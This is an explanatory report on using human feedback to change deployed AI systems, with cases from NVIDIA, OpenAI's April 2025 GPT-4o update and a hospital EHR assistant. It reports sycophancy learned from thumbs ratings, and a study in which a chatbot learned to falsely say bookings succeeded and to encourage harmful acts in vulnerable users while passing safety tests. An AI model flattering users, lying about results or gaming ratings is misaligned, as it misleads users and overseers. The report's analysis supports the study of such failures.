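# Human feedback as evidence for changing AI metrics, models and policies after deployment

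## How user and business feedback becomes grounds for changing an AI system

Companies, hospitals and public bodies keep changing their AI systems after release, based partly on evidence from the people who use them. Users rate answers, complain, rewrite drafts or cancel subscriptions. The organization then counts these reactions, works out what probably caused them, and changes a model, a setting or a rule. Tests before release cannot replace this evidence, because they mostly take place in controlled conditions and real users do things that no tester thought of.

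Post-deployment monitoring, the continued collection and review of evidence about a system after its release, is a young practice. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed it for the US standards agency NIST through three workshops and 87 papers, and found few agreed methods. One workshop participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly.

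### From one thumbs-down to a new model

The chip maker NVIDIA runs an internal chatbot, NVInfo AI, for its more than 30,000 employees. In the first three months after its release, an employee asked, "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" The chatbot replied that it did not have enough information, and the employee clicked the thumbs-down. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes what the company did with that thumbs-down and 494 others.

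A click carries very little information. NVIDIA's form has room for reasons, but users mostly left them out. This design is common. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, typically through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often with a list of preset reasons and a box for free text. It can also be unclear what a thumb refers to. When the researchers tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether a thumb below a single generated item rated that item or the whole feature.

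Engineers link each feedback click to a record of the exchange. For each answer, NVIDIA's system logs the question, the documents retrieved, the response time and the component that handled the request. Makers of consumer chatbots also keep the context. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user gives an answer from its chatbot Claude a thumbs up or down, and it removes the link to the user's ID before using the material for research or training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the same kind of rating on a ChatGPT answer makes the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected gave users no information about what would happen to their feedback.

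The log showed what went wrong with the vacation question. NVInfo AI's first component, the router, passes each question to one of seven specialised components. It had sent this one to the component that holds regional holiday calendars, but the answer was in the company's policies. The engineers then looked for the same fault elsewhere and attributed 26 of the 495 thumbs-downs, about 5%, to bad routing. They attributed about 3% more to a component that rewords questions and had, for instance, expanded an acronym wrongly. They classed the remaining 91.5% as "other errors".

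Part of the sorting fell to an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of other models. It flagged 140 routing decisions as wrong, of which 32 really were, so 77% of its flags were false alarms. (Shukla and colleagues give 77% as the rate at which the judge detected routing errors accurately, which is hard to square with their own counts.)

Sorting feedback makes it possible to count similar reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one person's bad experience does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the system, but many similar reports may. They want whoever collects the reports to link particular patterns to particular actions.

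Someone still has to interpret the pattern, because a complaint may reflect one user's taste. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. A company that retrained its model on that objection would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. The researchers used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to all users who ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. The vacation complaint clearly applies to other users, since any employee who asked would want the policy too.

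NVIDIA's engineers combined the 32 corrected routing examples with 729 others, removed duplicates, and used the result to train and test a smaller router. The 729 were presumably questions whose answers users had liked, since there were also 729 thumbs-ups. The old router had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and chose correctly 96% of the time. The new one, with 8 billion, now sent the vacation question to the right place, but its overall accuracy was still 96%.

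The measured gain was in size and speed. Routing time fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds, in a system that took about 12 seconds to answer. Retraining the rewording component in a similar way saved another 0.8 seconds and raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5% on test questions that a language model had generated from four real examples. These results make a decent case for a cheaper model, but a much weaker one for retraining as a remedy for users' complaints, because nine in ten complaints had some other cause.

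### What each kind of feedback records

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating, a complaint or a survey answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026) separates feedback from prompts by timing. Users write prompts to steer an answer in advance and give feedback to judge it afterwards, though in conversation one message can do both. Explicit feedback is useful because the user meant to express a judgement, but most users never give any, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't explain why they liked or disliked the answer.

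Implicit feedback is a judgement that someone infers from what a user does or says next, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a request or leaving. It is far more plentiful than explicit feedback because people produce it just by using the product, but the inference can easily be wrong. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who ignored an item may never have seen it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a chatbot user can be perfectly happy with an answer and not copy it, so failing to copy an answer is not evidence of dislike.

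Weak behavioural signals can still help predict what users prefer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A model that predicted the workers' preferences from the text alone was right 55% of the time, and adding the behavioural data raised this to 64%.

Business feedback is evidence from customers and commercial results, such as clicks, sales, cancellations and requests from client organisations. It overlaps with implicit feedback, since the same click can suggest what one person likes and, combined with millions of others, help measure revenue. Business feedback is good evidence of whether people pay for a product and keep using it, but it often leaves out why, and it can miss people who are affected by the system but are not customers. For example, a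 company that sells note-taking software to hospitals gets feedback from the hospital, which gets it from its doctors, so the company is far removed from the patients. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathers clinicians' notes on such a tool, looks for recurring errors and passes them to the vendor. Without a client like that, the vendor may know little about how its tool is used. Rao and colleagues report that developers often cannot see how people use their models unless the organisation running the product tells them.

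### The decisions that feedback can support

The same complaints may justify one decision but not another, depending mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how quickly someone could undo it.

A rollback, which replaces a released version with the previous one, needs the least evidence. The team already knows how the old version behaves, so an unnecessary rollback usually causes only a delay and some embarrassment. Google Cloud says Google rolls back when an error is "reasonably suspected" and investigates afterward. A sudden burst of complaints can justify a rollback before anyone knows the cause.

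Changing a prompt is faster still. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, and editing it takes little work and is easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company edited the prompt on a Sunday night to make an update of its GPT-4o model less flattering, then on Monday began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours. Default settings are similar, except that users who dislike a new default can often switch it back. Moderate evidence is enough for either change, provided that somebody checks afterwards that it has not made things worse for users who had no complaint.

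Retraining takes more work and has less predictable effects. For a large chatbot, it often includes reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. The score is called the reward signal. Companies usually combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and the weight they give each one affects how the model behaves. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings feed into a reward signal, the users who give them influence the responses everyone else gets. The company can keep the old model and return to it, but a subtle fault may do harm for some time before anyone notices.

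Retraining therefore needs evidence about what caused the complaints, and then evidence that the new model is better. Some of the evidence for improvement usually comes from an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of tasks without live users. NVIDIA's 96% came from such a test, on roughly 270 questions that the engineers had held back from training. Offline evaluations are quick and repeatable, but they cover only what their designers thought to include. OpenAI treats its offline evaluations as a stand-in for how useful a model will be.

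In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of its AI system to randomly chosen groups of live users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the version. But the test covers only what the company measures while the test runs. If the company measures thumbs ratings, the results also reflect whatever is unusual about the people who give them.

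Changing a metric can be as simple as adding a column to a dashboard, but the team will then judge every later model by the new number. If the new metric is a bad one, the damage is hard to see because the number everyone watches keeps going up. Complaints can show that the old metric missed something. To adopt a new one, a team also needs some sign that it follows the real goal more closely, such as agreement with expert reviewers or with what later happened to users.

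Written policies, such as a company's published rules for its model, a hospital's instructions to staff or a regulator's requirements, are the slowest to change. People arrange their work around a policy, so reversing it is disruptive even when the technical change would be quick. Feedback can reveal that a rule is causing trouble, but complaints cannot settle whose interests the rule should favour, and the people who would lose from a change may not have given feedback. A policy change therefore needs both evidence from everyone it will bind and an argument about values.

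### Where the inference goes wrong

All of these decisions involve a step from how some people reacted to what the system is like. Four things commonly spoil it.

User feedback is prone to selection bias, because the people or interactions that yield it may differ from those that do not. A participant in the NIST workshops expected users either to ignore pop-up surveys or to answer only when unhappy. NVIDIA's chatbot received about 2,000 questions a week, or some 26,000 in three months, and collected 1,224 ratings, which is under 5%. Shukla and colleagues thought that dissatisfied users were more likely to rate, yet thumbs-ups outnumbered thumbs-downs by 729 to 495. Both could be true if most users were satisfied, but this cannot be determined from the ratings alone because they don't cover the other 95% of questions. Tracking behaviour does not remove the problem, since some kinds of answer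 prompt more reactions regardless of quality. For example, people probably copy blocks of code more often than advice.

Sometimes the right people give feedback but cannot judge the outcome. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in chatbot answers that still read smoothly. In one, a programmer who wants to delete inactive accounts gets a database command that is missing the word "inactive" and its condition, so it deletes every account. A programmer who rated the answer before running the command might well give it a thumbs-up. Even a careful reader cannot detect some faults. In the study by Frik and colleagues, eBay users doubted that they or other users could tell whether an output broke copyright or privacy law.

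A score may also be a poor measure of the goal. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about, as when a company uses thumbs-ups to measure helpfulness. The proxy can work tolerably well until the company starts optimising for it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Even if helpful answers do get more thumbs-ups, a model trained on thumbs-ups will drift towards anything that earns them, and OpenAI found that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The model's score may then rise as it becomes sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

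The last problem is the feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the feedback that later changes it. An online shop that never displays a certain book will collect no clicks on it. If the shop's software treats the absence of clicks as a lack of interest, it will keep leaving the book out, and the continued absence of clicks will seem to confirm that customers aren't interested. The same thing can happen with chatbots when people learn not to ask about certain subjects. If NVIDIA hadn't changed its router, employees in Canada might have learned to look up their vacation days somewhere else, and the thumbs-downs on that subject would have stopped even though the router was still faulty.

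## Ratings, protest and usage figures in decisions about GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). User feedback changed the company's plans for the model twice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that users had liked in testing, then withdrew it within days because other users complained that it flattered them. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after a protest. It retired the model in February 2026, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The decision to release the update depended on ratings, and the decision to retire the model depended partly on the usage figure. The ratings and the usage figure may well have been accurate, but OpenAI concluded more from them than they could support.

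### The update of April 2025

A chatbot update starts as many slightly different retrained versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times and described how the company chose among the versions for its April update. OpenAI kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

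OpenAI changed several parts of HH's training, including how it handled memory and how recent its data was, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its longer account of the episode, published on 2 May, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

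Giving more weight to thumbs ratings can make a model flattering even if nobody wants that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points higher on the thumbs signal. If thumbs carry 20% of the weight, the flattering answer is 1 point behind overall (0.8 × −2 + 0.2 × 3 = −1), and training discourages it. If thumbs carry 50%, it is half a point ahead, and training encourages it. The switch comes at 40%, so a team that raised the weight in small steps would see little wrong until it passed that point.

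Before the launch, staff who specialise in ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand, and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway because users in the test had liked it. The two accounts differ on whether the company overrode a diagnosis of sycophancy or only a vague unease.

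OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the update had failed. It changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back the update on Monday.

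OpenAI published a short explanation that week and the longer one on Friday. The short one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one was more specific but called its findings an early assessment. Neither reports retraining HH without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery goes away, which would show whether the ratings caused it. The ratings are a plausible cause, and the company's engineers concluded that they were responsible, but the public evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

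The rollback was also only partial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to one of them, a version from late March called GG. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why the A/B test could not reveal the fault

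OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-ups, and thumbs-ups were also one of the measures in the A/B test. A good result on that measure therefore showed that the training had worked, but not whether thumbs-ups were the right thing to train for.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in one conversation out of ten the user is wrong about something and would rather not hear it. The old model corrects these users, and 40% of them approve. The new model agrees with them, and 80% approve. In the other nine conversations, both models have 70% approval. Overall approval is then 67% for the old model (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40) and 71% for the new one (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80). The new model's 4-point lead comes entirely from the conversations in which it gave worse answers by agreeing with users who were wrong.

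A bigger test would not have helped, because the fault lay in what OpenAI was asking users. With 10,000 ratings for each model, the margin of error on the 4-point gap (the range that chance alone would explain 95% of the time) is about 1.3 points either way. With a million ratings each, it is about 0.13. More data makes the company surer that users approve of the new model, which is true but irrelevant to that fault. Random assignment doesn't fix this either, because it deals with differences between the groups of users.

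OpenAI also measured how often people came back. But flattery can raise that figure too, so the two measures could agree and both be misleading. To catch the problem, the company needed a measure that didn't depend on the user being pleased. For instance, it could have taken conversations in which the user is known to be wrong and counted how often the model corrected the user. Sycophancy evaluations do roughly this, but the company's launch checks didn't include one. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

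OpenAI then trusted the complaints over the test, although the people who complained in public were a self-selected and unusually vocal group. Counting their complaints would have proved little, but when a complaint included a transcript, other people could read the exchange and judge it for themselves, which a rating doesn't allow. Nobody needed a representative sample to see what was wrong with the answer about the cereal cafe. Because OpenAI could easily go back to the previous version, this evidence was enough to justify a rollback, though not to show how many users the update had harmed.

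### Do people reward flattery?

The idea that human ratings favour agreement predates 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised the chance, and no single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points.

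Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training and was itself trained partly on such choices. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared sycophantic answers, which agreed with the user, to answers that corrected the misconception. The preference model scored the sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

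About five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which studied training closer to what OpenAI later did. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

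In a second setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some of them wanted encouragement for things like drug use. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot identified these users from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This is a severe case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. An A/B test would presumably have missed the problem too, since 98% of users would have noticed nothing and the rest would have approved of the harmful replies.

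Two obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, even as 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using an LLM judge to throw out bad conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all. The users were artificial, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings were unrealistic. Their experiments show that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens with real customers.

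The best evidence on real people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot, randomly assigned to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

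Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the non-sycophantic group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

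Users gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to mend a quarrel, but this may simply be because people dislike being condemned. According to an earlier version of the paper, released under almost the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiments included no balanced chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell from them how much people prefer flattery to tactful honesty.

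Two studies from late 2026 suggest that it is too simple to say models learn flattery from ratings because people like it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of human choices between answers, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. They scored how far each answer agreed with the user and checked whether people picked the one that agreed with them more.

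| Dataset | Who chose | Picked the more agreeable answer | Tie | Picked the less agreeable answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The average gaps in favour of the more agreeable answer are modest, and often largest where the user was right, but even a modest gap matters if a model is trained on it for long enough. The gaps also vary widely between groups. When the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena users and slightly negative among Community Alignment annotators. Chatbot Arena users are the closest of the three groups to ChatGPT users rating answers with a thumbs up or down, because they judge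 answers to their own questions. Cheng and colleagues found harm in this sort of moral or interpersonal conversation.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked when sycophancy first appears. Developers usually train a chatbot on huge amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on human preferences. Yang and colleagues tested three open models after each stage on three benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its later score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

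This is good evidence against blaming preference training for all sycophancy, and it is consistent with GG already being sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about HH, because Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on fixed sets of paired answers, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from its customers to a model already in use. The thumbs signal most likely amplified a tendency that GPT-4o already had, which is close to what OpenAI concluded.

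### What OpenAI changed, and whether sycophancy fell

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch checks. It said it would also treat behaviour problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to testing by hand, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. Its shorter account had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

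OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses the April mistake most directly, because the tone specialists' doubts could then have stopped the release. The early trials may help less. People who volunteer to test a chatbot are likely to be enthusiasts, and if the company asks them only whether they like the model, it will get the same answer it got from the A/B test. Measuring long-term satisfaction is better than counting thumbs-up ratings, but users can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always takes their side.

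OpenAI seems to have begun acting on evidence other than user approval. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. They also cite a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

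It is harder to say whether sycophancy has fallen more generally. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-5, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 agreed with the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time, but they are much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory had sometimes made the flattery worse, and it suggests that the problem could grow as chatbots remember more about their users. These studies show that sycophancy persisted in 2026, but they don't show whether OpenAI's new checks reduced it, because none ran the same test on successive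 versions of ChatGPT.

Commercial pressure pushed in the opposite direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, some of whom had been telling OpenAI so since August. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT that day, partly to get rid of a confusing model menu. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no notice period and that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August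 all paying users had it back in their menu, and OpenAI had promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work, including one from the owner of a creative business who had built routines around it. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model also tended to use the language of rights. But the posts came from 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

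Wu later gathered 61,846 original posts from the period up to the end of March 2026. They show that the protest lasted, and they include many reasons for wanting the model, such as doubts that its successors were an adequate replacement. But we can't infer from them what share of users felt this way, because the number of posts depends on how often the most committed people write.

OpenAI did not need that number to decide to restore the model. Bringing back a model that had been running the week before was easy and reversible, and the protest was enough to show that some customers had lost something they relied on. The company also used the feedback in later models. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) credits GPT-4o users with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a more appealing personality, more help with creative ideas, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

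OpenAI gave notice on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that these improvements were now in place and that most people had moved on to GPT-5.2. By its figures, 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

### What the 0.1% measures

Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o after August 2025. The notice doesn't make clear whether OpenAI included free users in its count of "users". If it did, they were counted as not choosing GPT-4o even though they couldn't select it.

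The published figure can be corrected by dividing the share of all users who chose GPT-4o by the fraction of users who had the choice. OpenAI's notice doesn't give that fraction. If it were 5%, to take an illustrative number, then out of 100 million people using ChatGPT on some day, 5 million could have picked GPT-4o, and 100,000, or 0.1% of the total, did. That is 2% of those who could, twenty times the published figure. If 10% had the choice, the result would be 1%, and if 2% had it, the result would be 5%.

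A daily figure also undercounts people who use a model only occasionally. If everyone who used GPT-4o did so two days a week, spread evenly, 100,000 daily users would represent 350,000 different people (100,000 × 7 ÷ 2). The figure also gives the same weight to a novelist who worked with the model for six hours and someone who opened it once out of curiosity.

Defaults also affect usage figures, because most people use whatever model a product gives them. Willison pointed out that before GPT-5, many users had stuck with GPT-4o for this reason, without seeing what the newer models could do. GPT-4o's high usage in 2024 and low usage in 2026 are therefore both weak evidence of whether people preferred it.

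OpenAI's own changes may have lowered the usage figure further. Wu recounts that Turley confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had picked. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for this, but people who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to select it, and some presumably stopped using it or cancelled their subscriptions. Through the same feedback loop, the company's treatment of the model may have helped produce the low usage that later justified its removal.

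### A loud minority or a hidden need

Those who think OpenAI was right can accept all of these corrections. After six months in which anybody who paid could use GPT-4o, only 2% of them were using it on a given day, and maintaining an old model takes effort that could go into the ones most people use. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical comparison of GPT generations from March 2026, disputes the claim that the successors had lost their empathy, and treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were worse. Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this view, since a chatbot that flatters people makes them want to come back whether or not it is good for them.

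The other side can reply that even 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 800 million in late 2025, would be 800,000 people. OpenAI has taken a similar percentage seriously in another context. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, as part of its safety work, the company published its safety team's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. How much a small group should count depends on what is at stake for each person in it, which a usage rate does not measure. The work-related complaints in Lai's sample are also hard to dismiss as grief, and even an unhealthy attachment is a reason to withdraw the model carefully.

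The 0.1% figure supports one of OpenAI's two reasons for retiring GPT-4o much better than the other. Even after the corrections, it is decent evidence that the retirement would disrupt few people on any one day. It is very poor evidence that the newer models had replaced what GPT-4o did for the people who still chose it, because those people already had access to the newer models. To test that, OpenAI could have asked them what they used GPT-4o for, then given a random half of the volunteers GPT-5.2 with its warmer settings and compared how both groups were doing in their work and lives after a month or two. Asking only which model they preferred would have repeated the mistake of April 2025.

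OpenAI has since given users more notice before retiring models. In May 2026, it announced that it would retire two more little-used models from ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 after 30 days and o3 after 90 days.

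## Estimating a hospital assistant's quality from the few answers users rate

A hospital assistant has fewer users than ChatGPT, so rare ratings don't add up to a large number, and most of its users are too busy to rate anything. At one American academic medical centre, staff can question a language model about a patient from inside the patient's electronic record and give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) reports 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, of which staff rated 1,196, or 1.6%.

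Unell and colleagues don't name the system, but it is almost certainly ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine opened to about 7,000 clinicians that September. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026), by ChatEHR's developers Shah, Ambers and colleagues, reports that roughly 5% of users give any feedback.

The staff who rate answers are not representative of all staff. Residents (doctors in specialist training) use the assistant often but seldom rate it, while registered nurses rate much more readily. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete records and a few deliberate tests, Unell and colleagues had 878 rated questions, including 189 from registered nurses and 21 from residents. Overall, staff gave a thumbs-down to one in three of the rated answers.

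We can't conclude that the other two thirds of the assistant's answers are good, because a thumbs-down is not the same as an error and the 1.6% of interactions that users rated may be quite different from the rest.

### Predicting a thumbs-down

Unell and colleagues wanted to predict a rejection before the assistant wrote its answer. A hospital that could do this might show a warning, run extra checks or decline to answer. The researchers used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the total into a probability. The evidence was the question's wording, the user's job and department, and which of two OpenAI models would answer.

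They trained the predictor on the first eight weeks of ratings and used the next four to choose its settings. Then they tested it on 19 further weeks, retraining it after each week on all the ratings collected so far. This is a realistic test because staff always gave the ratings used for testing later than those used for training.

The predictor achieved an AUROC of 0.719. If you pick one rejected and one accepted question at random, it gives the rejected one the higher risk about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, scored about 0.53 at best when asked to make the same prediction.

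Most of the predictor's success came from information about who was asking. It scored 0.618 with only the wording of the question, and 0.715 with the user's job and department and the model used, but not the question. Adding the question to those details improved the score very little.

In cardiology, for example, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and reason for admission. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians want more specific detail, while a high-level summary may be enough for nurse practitioners' work. This is plausible, but two or three dissatisfied cardiologists could also account for all nine rejections. Across the whole hospital, physicians rejected 32.9% of the answers they rated, which is about average.

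Rejection rates also differed by model. Staff rejected 47% of rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. This difference alone doesn't justify dropping GPT-4o mini, because the system decides which model gets which question and may have given it harder ones. An A/B test that assigned questions at random would show whether the model itself explains the difference.

The predictor is less useful than one might expect from its AUROC. At the setting that flags the fewest answers, it flagged 25 of the 427 in the test set, and staff had rejected 22 of those. That may be accurate enough to justify withholding an answer, but the predictor missed the other 146 rejections. And because the score depends heavily on job and department, the hospital would mostly be withholding answers from staff in certain jobs and departments. At the setting that flags the most, the predictor caught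 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 answers, and people will soon stop reading a warning that appears 97% of the time.

### Why a rejection is not an error

Staff may accept a wrong answer, or reject a correct one because it is too long or misses the point of their question. Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of ChatEHR conversations and had a language model compare 719 summaries with the patients' records. The summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the records did not support, and about half contained two or more. Yet 67% to 73% of the ratings on summaries were positive, depending on how the team classified the requests. Some of the unsupported claims were probably trivial, and no clinician checked them all, so the gap between approval and accuracy may be smaller than these figures suggest.

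Omissions are harder still for a user to catch. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine language models on questions about real patients. Several were much stronger than the two in the hospital's assistant, but even the best left out roughly a quarter of the facts in clinician-checked reference answers. Some of these omissions are debatable, since the models did better when the researchers allowed for more than one good answer. In a sample of responses, 99.2% of what the models said was in the record.

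A user who reads such an answer sees only true statements and has no reason to object. The cardiologist who noticed that the pacemaker was missing from the summary presumably knew about it already. So the staff best able to reject an incomplete summary already know the patient and need the summary least.

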